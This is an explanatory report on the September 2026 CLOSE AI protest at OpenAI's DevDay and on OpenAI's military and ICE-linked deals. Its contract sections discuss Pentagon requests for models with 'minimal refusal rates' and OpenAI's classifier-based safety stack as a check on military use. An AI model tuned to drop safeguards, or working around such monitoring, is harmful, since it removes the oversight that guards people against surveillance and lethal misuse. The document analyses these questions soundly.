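# The CloseAI rally at OpenAI's DevDay, September 2026: its demands and the evidence behind them

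## What happened outside DevDay on 29 September 2026

On the morning of Tuesday 29 September 2026, a coalition of activist and labour groups rallied in San Francisco against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under the name "CLOSE AI". They met beside Fort Mason, the waterfront venue hosting OpenAI's annual developer conference, DevDay. Bay Resistance, a Bay Area organising group, announced the rally and led the coalition. It wanted OpenAI to stop contracting with the US military and with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that arrests and deports people. It also wanted the company to sign a pledge to defend elections, and it asked the public to quit ChatGPT.

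The military customer is the US Department of Defense, also known as the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI was by then one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* that the company planned to raise $30 billion in a round that could value it at around $1.4 trillion.

### The demands

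OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon had already drawn protesters in San Francisco on 3 March and set off QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott the company's chatbots (Local News Matters, 2026). The demand about ICE concerns a less direct connection, through a hiring tool that uses OpenAI's models. The election demand refers to the Businesses for Democracy Pledge, which commits a company to informing its staff about voting and opposing interference with elections. May Day Strong, a national coalition of labour and community groups, had been asking large companies to sign it.

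These requests differ greatly in how much OpenAI would have to give up. Dropping the military and ICE as customers means turning away current and future government business. Signing the pledge would not require the company to drop any customers. Anyone with an account can act on the appeal to quit ChatGPT without a decision from OpenAI.

### The morning at Marina Green

The organisers announced the rally for 7:30 to 10:00 a.m. at Marina Green, near Fillmore Street, next to the conference site. Willison (2026), already in the room at 9:27 a.m., noted in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* that the keynote would start in half an hour. The rally was therefore due to run while attendees arrived and to end at about the time the keynote began.

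DevDay was a natural target for a group that wanted attention, because OpenAI had advertised it as the company's "biggest event of the year". It was a less obvious place to find the people who decide on government contracts. After the keynote, the published programme consisted of working sessions for software developers, on topics such as handing whole problems to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, tracing a 2 a.m. outage with an AI agent, and cutting the cost of each completed task. Most of the people walking past the banners were probably OpenAI's customers, or developers who might become customers, so the setting suited a boycott appeal better than a demand about the Pentagon.

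In a release posted the same day on the open-publishing site Indybay, the organisers named Bay Resistance and the Sunrise Movement, a youth-led climate group. *2026 OpenAI 开发者日遭多个组织抗议* (杨, 2026) adds the Tech Workers Coalition, a network of technology industry workers, and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), one of the largest unions in the United States. It is a short item on the Chinese news site DoNews that relays a report by the American technology site The Verge. 杨 put the total at more than 15 organisations but named only Bay Resistance, the Tech Workers Coalition and the SEIU, so most of the coalition's membership remains unconfirmed.

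According to 杨, protesters wore cardboard robot costumes and waved prop scythes, and a banner carried a slogan that the Chinese text renders as "people matter more than AI". The Italian news agency LaPresse, in a text reprinted in Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), described people marching, chanting and carrying signs outside the Fort Mason Center. The organisers had announced Marina Green as the location, but both press accounts put the protest outside the conference itself. The crowd may have met on the green and then marched to the venue, which would explain the difference.

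Jane Martin and a 16-year-old named Kit were among the speakers who argued the coalition's case. Speakers also brought up the possibility of OpenAI selling shares to the public.

The protest seems to have been peaceful, though the evidence is thin. The statement that there were no incidents or clashes comes from a summary that Zazoom placed above LaPresse's text, and LaPresse itself did not say whether there were any. Neither LaPresse nor 杨 mentioned any arrests.

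### How many people came

The organisers counted about 100 people. LaPresse wrote of "dozens of activists". 杨 called the protest "large-scale".

The news agency's "dozens" is easy to reconcile with the organisers' count of about 100, because "dozens" can mean nearly a hundred. Organisers have an interest in a high count, but the agency, which has no such interest, described a crowd of the same order or somewhat smaller. About 100 is therefore a reasonable figure to use, perhaps as an upper estimate, though it is the organisers' own number and no independent count is known.

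"Large-scale" is harder to defend. It may be an inference from the number of organisations, which is a poor guide to the number of people. If more than 15 groups shared a crowd of 100, the average group brought about six. The list of sponsors shows that many organisations were willing to put their names to the rally, but very little about how many of their members would turn out on a Tuesday morning, when many of them would have been at work.

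### What the protest was about

The accounts differ more over the subject of the protest than over its size. The organisers' release focuses mainly on ICE, the military and elections. In 杨's summary of The Verge, the protesters mainly objected to the environmental effects of data centres and the concentration of power in the AI industry. LaPresse reported that protesters demanded OpenAI cut its ties with the Trump administration and called for more regulation of AI companies. A labour video group emphasised Palestine.

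Some of the difference is in wording. "Cut ties with the Trump administration" is a fair but broad paraphrase of a demand to stop working for the Pentagon and ICE. Taken literally, it would also cover every civilian agency. The call for regulation is a different kind of request, because OpenAI can support or oppose a law but cannot pass one.

Data centres and Palestine are different subjects, and the make-up of the coalition probably helps explain why both came up. A climate group, a union and a network of technology workers can agree on a short list of demands and still bring their own placards. A reporter who describes those placards will give a different account from the press release, and both can be accurate. The release is the better source for what the coalition wanted OpenAI to do, because its members had to agree on the text. The reporters' accounts are better evidence of what motivated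 the people who came, although 杨 condensed The Verge's report into four sentences in another language, which may have shifted some of the emphasis.

The coalition's demands concerned OpenAI's government customers and its stance on elections, and would apply even if its models were perfectly safe. But because of the rally's timing, a reader could also easily conclude that the crowd had come to demand a pause in AI development. On Monday, the day before the rally, OpenAI had said it would hold back a new model because of concerns raised by its own researchers. LaPresse reported this alongside the protest and added that people in the industry had been calling for slower progress so that safety measures could catch up.

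### Inside the hall, and OpenAI's response

Scribner (2026) reported in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that OpenAI unveiled more than 20 products and features that day. They included Dots, an always-on assistant that carries out tasks in the background, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that the company says comes close to its more powerful Astra model on coding and computer use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that the company had reached its goal of building an "AI research intern", according to Constantin (2026) in *'We now have an AI research intern'*.

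OpenAI is not known to have commented on the rally. The protest also received little attention in coverage of the conference. Scribner wrote that OpenAI faced "intense scrutiny" over whether anyone can safely control increasingly autonomous AI systems, but the article does not mention the protesters outside.

Constantin reported that Altman told the broadcaster CNBC he had no timeline for a stock market listing, one of the subjects the speakers had raised. Nothing suggests that the rally prompted the remark, and there is no sign that the company answered the protesters that day on the Pentagon, ICE or the pledge. Its case for the Pentagon deal comes from earlier in the year, when it defended the deal against the March protesters.

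## OpenAI's agreements with the US military and what they permit

OpenAI has made several arrangements with the Department of War since 2025, though the organisers' release describes its military business as a "$200M contract". The arrangement that set off the March protests, for use on classified networks, is an amendment to the $200 million agreement. The $200 million is a ceiling, and according to public records the government had committed about one per cent of it by the spring of 2026.

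### From a ban on military use to the 2025 agreement

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a narrower ban on developing weapons, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Microsoft, however, licensed OpenAI's technology and offered it through its Azure cloud service under different policies. As a Microsoft customer, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models in 2023 while OpenAI itself still prohibited military use, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

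In June 2025 the department made an agreement with OpenAI directly. According to the award notice, reproduced in HigherGov's contract-database entry *HQ08832590012*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the agreement, which had a stated value of $200 million. OpenAI was to build prototypes for problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work. In its own announcement, OpenAI gave gentler examples, such as health care for service members and their families, purchasing data and cyber defence, and said that every use had to follow its usage policies.

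At signing, the government obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, only $1,999,998. By 31 March 2026, when HigherGov's record last changed, the total had risen by one dollar and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Breaking Defense (2025) had contrasted the award with other big Pentagon technology contracts, which often have a huge headline value but guarantee only a small part of it. So far, OpenAI's looks much like those contracts. The company's annualised revenue had reached $25 billion by the end of February 2026, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, so even the full ceiling, spread over two years, would add less than half a per cent. Dropping the agreement would therefore barely affect OpenAI's revenue, though the company might also lose larger contracts later.

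In July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's award was probably the agreement already announced in June, since the office and the ceiling are the same.

### Which deals are separate

When OpenAI announced the classified deal at the end of February 2026, outsiders could not tell what kind of contract it was. Tillipman, who works on government procurement law at George Washington University, pointed out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the company used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably. Tillipman considered the omission serious because the type of contract helps determine what a supplier can refuse. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) makes the same point. An ordinary federal contract has standard clauses and a set procedure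 for disputes. An "other transaction" agreement, the form the Pentagon used for the 2025 prototypes, leaves nearly all of these terms to negotiation.

Contract papers released in September largely support the organisers' description of a single contract. The news site The Intercept received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes the document of 27 February as the latest version of the existing Pentagon agreement. However, the $200 million dates from eight months before the classified deal and was not its price.

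The same documents show a closer relationship than a software sale. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and likely future uses, and could receive briefings on military missions and threats in return. Their engineers and policy staff were also to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. One stated aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

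Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, found a separate $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and the military's cyberwarfare command, the largest federal payment to OpenAI on the public record. On 1 May 2026 the department announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary whether OpenAI's May terms matched those of February and requested the full text of all eight agreements (Warren, 2026). The May announcement may therefore cover the February deal, a revision of it or something new.

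| Date | Arrangement | Value | Military office | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Prototype agreement | Ceiling of $200 million, about $2 million obligated by March 2026 | CDAO | Prototypes for combat and office work |
| 27 February 2026 | Amendment to the prototype agreement | No separate figure known | Presumably the same | Use on classified networks |
| Active in March 2026 | Cyber Command contract | $3.5 million | US Cyber Command | Unclear |
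| 1 May 2026 | Announcement covering eight companies | Unknown | Department of War | Use on classified networks |
| Announced February 2026, live 31 August | ChatGPT on the GenAI.mil portal | Unknown | Department of War | Unclassified work |

### How the quarrel with Anthropic shaped the deal

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. It had its own prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from Palantir. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

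In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put those limits in question with a memo requiring every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic refused to sign an expanded agreement unless it explicitly prohibited the two uses. Zvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the company was willing to continue under its existing contract or help wind it down.

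On 27 February Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. This label means that the government considers a supplier a danger to national security, and it restricts the use of the supplier's products in government work. The US government had previously reserved it for foreign adversaries. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI announced its deal within hours.

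This looked odd because OpenAI claimed the same two limits that the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for demanding, plus a third. Tillipman's explanation is that the companies differed on who should interpret the limits. Anthropic reportedly sought flat prohibitions that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits that refer to existing law and department policy, which the government interprets. OpenAI's terms removed the Pentagon's risk of a supplier switching off its system during an operation.

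### The terms published in February

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs of the contract. They begin by permitting the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided that use is consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and well-established safety and oversight protocols. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that these qualifications add almost nothing, because "applicable law" repeats "lawful", the operational requirements are the department's own, and the military could write the protocols itself.

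The law prohibits very few weapons. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* cites statutes on chemical and biological weapons and occasional limits on mines, none of which concerns AI. Warren notes in her letter that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in warfare.

**Autonomous weapons.** This limit has been worded in at least three ways. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reported that Altman spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force" on the night of 27 February. The next day, OpenAI listed the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons as a red line. Under the contract, the system will not "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Only the red line is a flat ban, since the contract's restriction applies only where a rule requires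 human control.

The most important rule here is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the contract cites by its date, January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is a looser standard than human control, and the Pentagon decides what counts as appropriate.

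**Surveillance.** The contract's second paragraph requires intelligence work involving private information to comply with a list of authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs wiretapping for intelligence purposes. The contract rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", roughly citizens and permanent residents, "as consistent with these authorities". It also forbids domestic law enforcement unless the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it. All these laws bind the department whether or not a contract mentions them. Repeating them gives OpenAI a possible claim for breach of contract but does not reduce the government's existing powers.

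OpenAI says it supplies the models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. It keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, which consists of the trained behaviour, filters and monitoring software around a model. OpenAI can update the classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests, and says they let it check independently whether anyone is crossing its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop".

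The released papers partly support this account. The amendment of 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work with military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field such as cyberwarfare. It has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but the comparison is weak because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

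### Did OpenAI agree to a model that rarely refuses?

One released version of the contract, numbered P00003, calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" built for national security with "minimal refusal rates". This clause seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it would not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final agreement leaves it out. The government's lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later and said after some days that it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

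The papers establish that the department wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one, and both parties have now denied it in specific terms. The 27 February version keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text under it, which would settle the question.

### Does the contract freeze today's law?

If the limits depend on law and department policy, the government could loosen them by changing either. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today", so use must meet those standards even if the rules later change. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

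Howard and Versweyveld conclude that the published text does not achieve this. Their main authority is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a Supreme Court case about savings banks whose contracts required them to follow "all applicable" statutes and regulations. The Court read that as a duty to follow new laws as they took effect. Parties who want to hold a contract to the law as it stood on a given date use a "freezing clause", and the published text has none.

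Some of their other cases fit less well. *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911) concerned a ban by Congress on free railway passes, which overrode an older contract that had granted them. The law in that case became stricter after the contract was signed, whereas OpenAI's critics worry about rules becoming looser. OpenAI could have asked the government to promise not to use its product in a particular way, even if that use later became legal. Such a promise would not obviously give up any power to legislate.

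The date attached to Directive 3000.09 gives OpenAI some support, since a dated reference can point to a fixed version. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing weapons before deployment, and the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. So even on a generous reading, OpenAI has preserved only a duty to test autonomous weapons and perhaps a policy that already allows them.

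### The March amendment

Critics immediately attacked the surveillance wording. On 2 March OpenAI published two sentences that add to the original wording without replacing it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had approached the under secretary of defence for research and engineering about changes, and that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet formally signed it.

| Subject | February wording | March addition |
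|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | No having the system "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans |
| Data bought from companies | No mention | The department understands the limit to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", even with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
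| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work allowed if it complies with the listed laws | By OpenAI's account, no use by agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where rules require human control | No change |

The mention of purchased data is the largest improvement, because it covers something the listed laws leave open. The promise about intelligence agencies is harder to assess because OpenAI paraphrased the clause instead of publishing it. Altman said that work for those agencies would need "a follow-on modification" to the contract (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

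Most of the criticism concerned the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tillipman wrote that "intentionally" leaves room to argue about information on Americans that turns up during another task. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to "deliberate" for the same reason, noting that the government has said for years that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally, while watching foreigners. The opening words of the first sentence, "consistent with applicable laws", are also ambiguous. They might reinforce the ban, or they might limit it to what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the second reading fits the rest of the agreement better.

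### Bought location data, taken through the clauses

Suppose analysts at a combatant command buy six months of phone location records for San Francisco from a data broker. The records have device numbers but no names. The analysts load them into OpenAI's model on a classified network.

Government bodies may lawfully buy commercially available data, and no law stops them from having an AI system analyse it, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). Warren's letter says that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Buying and analysing such data therefore passes the "all lawful purposes" test, and whether the agreement permits it depends on the narrower clauses.

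The analysts might first ask which phones were at a demonstration on a given morning and where each phone was the following night. Under the February wording, the department could have argued that data on open sale is not "private information" and that a request about one place and one morning is not "unconstrained". OpenAI rejected such readings at the time. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said in a statement carried by TechYes that the system could not analyse Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". OpenAI's position is much stronger under the March wording, because the request is deliberate, its targets are mostly Americans, and the clause names purchased data. The department could still claim that a device number is not "identifiable" information, but a phone's nightly location usually identifies its owner.

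If the analysts asked for every phone that came near any of forty suspected foreign agents, the model would have to search the movements of everyone in the dataset. The results would include Americans who happened to sit in the same café as an agent. The department could say that it was looking for foreigners and picked up the Americans incidentally, and the published clauses do not clearly rule that out. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* lists this among the questions the March text left open. The promise about intelligence agencies may not help either, because a combatant command is not an agency like the NSA.

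OpenAI's classifiers might block the second request anyway. The department could reply that the request was lawful and that the contract allows all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which would prevail, and the answer is not in the published text.

The protesters' claim about mass surveillance was therefore a fair description of the February wording. It is too strong for the first request, which the contract now appears to prohibit, but it still holds for searches that have a foreign purpose and include large numbers of Americans.

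### Lethal autonomous weapons

OpenAI's best argument on weapons is technical. The company says that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model running on the weapon itself, which OpenAI does not provide. This is persuasive for a drone that has to choose its own targets after losing its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could in principle send it instructions. For connected weapons, OpenAI has to rely on its safety stack and on a contract restriction that applies only where the rules require human control.

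A more likely use is proposing targets for people to approve, which the red lines do not mention. The Intercept recounts a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. People presumably approved the strikes. The published terms would not stop OpenAI's models from being used in the same way. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, so a version that helped with this would have to refuse fewer requests.

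The protesters have a good case that the agreement permits lethal uses. Whether it permits autonomous lethal uses depends on a Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite, and on technical limits that OpenAI controls for now. None of the released documents shows the department using OpenAI's models to select targets or direct weapons.

### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI says the US military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it. It also says it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. Altman conceded that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

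Altman also said at a conference in early March that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies," and that it is bad for society if companies abandon the democratic process because they dislike whoever is in charge. Some critics share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that corporations should not decide matters of war that are the state's responsibility. EFF likewise does not want the public's privacy to depend on a few executives and officials. But these critics disagree with Altman about what should happen until Congress acts. EFF wants companies to put "actual muscle" behind their commitments, while OpenAI is willing to supply the technology under the law as it stands.

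In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's guardrails "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said that its assessment was out of date. Amodei was also a competitor who had just lost the business. Independent lawyers reached a similar but milder view. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI wrote that the February text required the department to follow the law and its own policies, but that the department could change those policies whenever it liked. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, also thought that the restrictions added little to "all lawful use".

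They had only extracts of the contract to judge. In March, The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language and received links to Altman's earlier statements. In September, the company again did not provide the full contract. OpenAI may have stronger terms than it has published, but it had good reason to publish the strongest ones.

Tillipman (2026) gives the most favourable outside assessment of the safety stack, arguing that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety software might limit the military more in practice than the prohibitions Anthropic wanted. Contract terms are usually enforced after a violation, through a dispute that can take months or years, while a classifier can stop a request as it arrives. OpenAI's control depends on the Pentagon's willingness to accept it. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and he hoped that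 good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms, but that would come too late to prevent the disputed use. Ending the contract might also be difficult. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

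### The court rulings on Anthropic

Two court rulings shortly before the rally made it clearer what happens to a supplier that says no. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, four days before the rally, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

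The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, whose main assurance to the public is that it can update the classifiers and guardrails around a model while the military is using it. The cases differ because OpenAI has the Pentagon's consent and Anthropic no longer did. But if OpenAI blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, the government would have a precedent for treating the block as a threat.

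The ruling also affects the protesters' first demand. The designation punished a company for trying to restrict military work it had already taken on, not for declining new work. Still, OpenAI's executives would have to consider that the government might retaliate if they withdrew, since one court had just let such a designation stand.

### ChatGPT for three million staff

By the time of the rally, OpenAI's military work extended well beyond the classified networks. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT, to GenAI.mil, its internal portal for AI tools. Google's Gemini was already available there, and xAI's Grok arrived at the same time (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The rollout gives about three million military and civilian staff access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military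 and civilian workers access*). They may use ChatGPT Mil for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work".

Most of this is probably office work, far from the uses that worried the protesters, but the limits on it are less clear than those on the classified system. Albergotti (2026) reported in February, in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the portal deal. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses", which by Albergotti's account meant that OpenAI could not add its own restrictions. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes built-in safety controls and protections for the department's data. The March surveillance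 wording is in the classified agreement, and OpenAI's published account of that agreement does not specify whether the wording also covers ChatGPT Mil.

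## How OpenAI's models reach ICE

According to the organisers' release, ICE screens its recruits with a hiring tool built on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. That was accurate in January 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the tool as retired in July, before the rally. It is still unclear who supplied the model to ICE and whether any of the agency's other tools run on OpenAI's models.

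### The résumé tool in the DHS inventory

Federal agencies have to publish an annual inventory of how they use AI. DHS posted its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026, with more than 200 active entries. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). ICE had added 25 entries since the previous summer. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that one of them was an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which used GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates. ICE had started using it in January 2026.

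DHS rated the tool "high-impact", a label the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reserves for AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The department therefore accepted that the scores could strongly influence hiring. A high-impact system needs testing before deployment, an impact assessment and a plan for monitoring harm, among other safeguards. ICE had not finished any of these three when the inventory came out, although the tool was already in use.

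OMB gave agencies until 3 April to meet the requirements or "safely discontinue" the system. DHS did not update its inventory until July, when it listed the résumé tool as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The *Glossary* on a website that republishes the inventory defines "retired" as no longer in use. In mid-September, two weeks before the rally, FedScoop's *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (2026) also listed the tool among those ICE had recently dropped.

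ICE may have dropped it because of the unfinished safeguards, since the April deadline fell between the two versions of the inventory. But DHS did not answer FedScoop's request for comment, and ICE was also under scrutiny for how it vetted new staff. The organisers may have worked from the January version.

In August the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)). Under that advice, ICE might be able to bring back a similar tool without completing the safeguards it left unfinished the first time.

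### From a résumé to a score

ICE gave the tool an applicant's résumé, GPT-4 reviewed the text, and the tool produced a score. Hiring staff presumably used the scores to decide which applicants to consider, but FedScoop's account does not cover the scoring criteria, whether a low score ended an application, whether a person also read every résumé, or which company built the tool. Such gaps are typical of the federal inventories. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the inventories for descriptions that are usually a single sentence and rarely longer than a paragraph.

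The missing detail about human review matters because if staff read only the high scorers, the model would in effect be rejecting people. If they read every résumé and used the score only to decide the order, a bad score would just delay an applicant.

A model that reads a résumé also has only the applicant's own account of their career, so it cannot verify that someone spent six years as a deputy sheriff. Wade Billings of the Theia Institute, a technology think tank, told FedScoop that applicants who learn what the system prefers can rewrite their résumés to suit it. Billings also warned of bias by age and race, a general concern about this kind of software, but did not cite any test of ICE's tool.

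The harm a wrong score could do depends on the checks that follow. Foley (2026) reports in *ICE whistleblower warned of 'unprecedented lowering of standards' during hiring spree* that in August 2025 an ICE official who supervised background checks warned the DHS inspector general that the agency was making final job offers before completing fingerprinting, identity verification or credit checks. Foley's news agency, the Associated Press, found that some recruits had serious financial problems or had been accused of misconduct in earlier jobs. Applicants rarely put such things on a résumé, so even a very good screening tool would probably have missed them.

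ICE announced in January 2026 that it had hired 12,000 officers in less than a year. The inventory dates the first use of the GPT-4 tool to the same month. If that date is right, ICE hired nearly all of those officers without the tool.

### The recruits sent to the wrong training

Two weeks before DHS posted the inventory, NBC News reported that an AI tool's error had sent ICE recruits into field offices without proper training. The tool was supposed to find applicants with law enforcement experience, who needed only four weeks of online training. Everyone else had to take an eight-week course in person at a federal centre in Georgia, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The tool put anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" on the short course. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* reports that these people included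 compliance officers and applicants who had only written that they wanted to become ICE officers. NBC's sources, two unnamed law enforcement officials, did not know how many recruits the error had affected.

No source establishes that this was the GPT-4 tool. FedScoop wrote that it was unclear whether the two were the same, and the AI Incident Database's entry, *Unknown AI-assisted résumé screening technology*, does not identify the system.

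The faulty tool and the GPT-4 tool were probably different. The error happened during the 2025 hiring surge, before the GPT-4 tool's listed start in January 2026. The faulty tool sorted recruits between two training courses, whereas the inventory says the GPT-4 tool scored candidates. Mistaking a bank's compliance officer for a police officer also looks more like the result of a crude keyword search than a typical GPT-4 error, though a badly instructed model could make the same mistake.

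The dates are the best of this evidence, but those in the inventory are not fully reliable. In January, DHS listed an ICE translation tool as not yet deployed, but in July it gave the tool's start date as June 2025. ICE could likewise have used an early version of the résumé tool before its official start date.

### Does OpenAI have a contract with ICE?

The coalition demanded that OpenAI stop contracting with ICE, but it is uncertain whether the two have a contract. FedScoop's reports on the inventory name OpenAI's model but don't mention any agreement with ICE. The largest OpenAI contract that Poulson found in the public spending records was with Cyber Command, so any ICE contract there would have to be smaller. But if ICE bought the model through another firm, the records would normally show that firm's name, not OpenAI's.

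ICE may not need its own agreement with OpenAI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, had a deal that gave agencies ChatGPT for $1 each. That deal was due to expire on 30 September, the day after the rally. Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that the GSA announced a replacement on 10 September, which runs to the end of 2028. Agencies will pay half price for what they use, with no minimum spend. They can buy directly from OpenAI, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces.

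Will does not mention ICE, but the deal covers all federal employees, which would ordinarily include ICE's. To refuse ICE, OpenAI would have to exclude one agency from an offer it made to the entire government, which might require the GSA's consent.

OpenAI's options depend on which route ICE uses:

| Route | Evidence | What OpenAI could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | The GSA deal permits it, but no ICE order is on record | The sale itself, or its renewal |
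| Reseller | The GSA deal permits it, but no ICE order is on record | The reseller's right to supply ICE, if their contract allows |
| Cloud provider | ICE developed a translation tool with Microsoft Azure, model not named | Possibly nothing without the provider's agreement |
| Contractor's product | Palantir's tools for ICE use commercial language models, makers not named | The contractor's access, or permission for this particular use |

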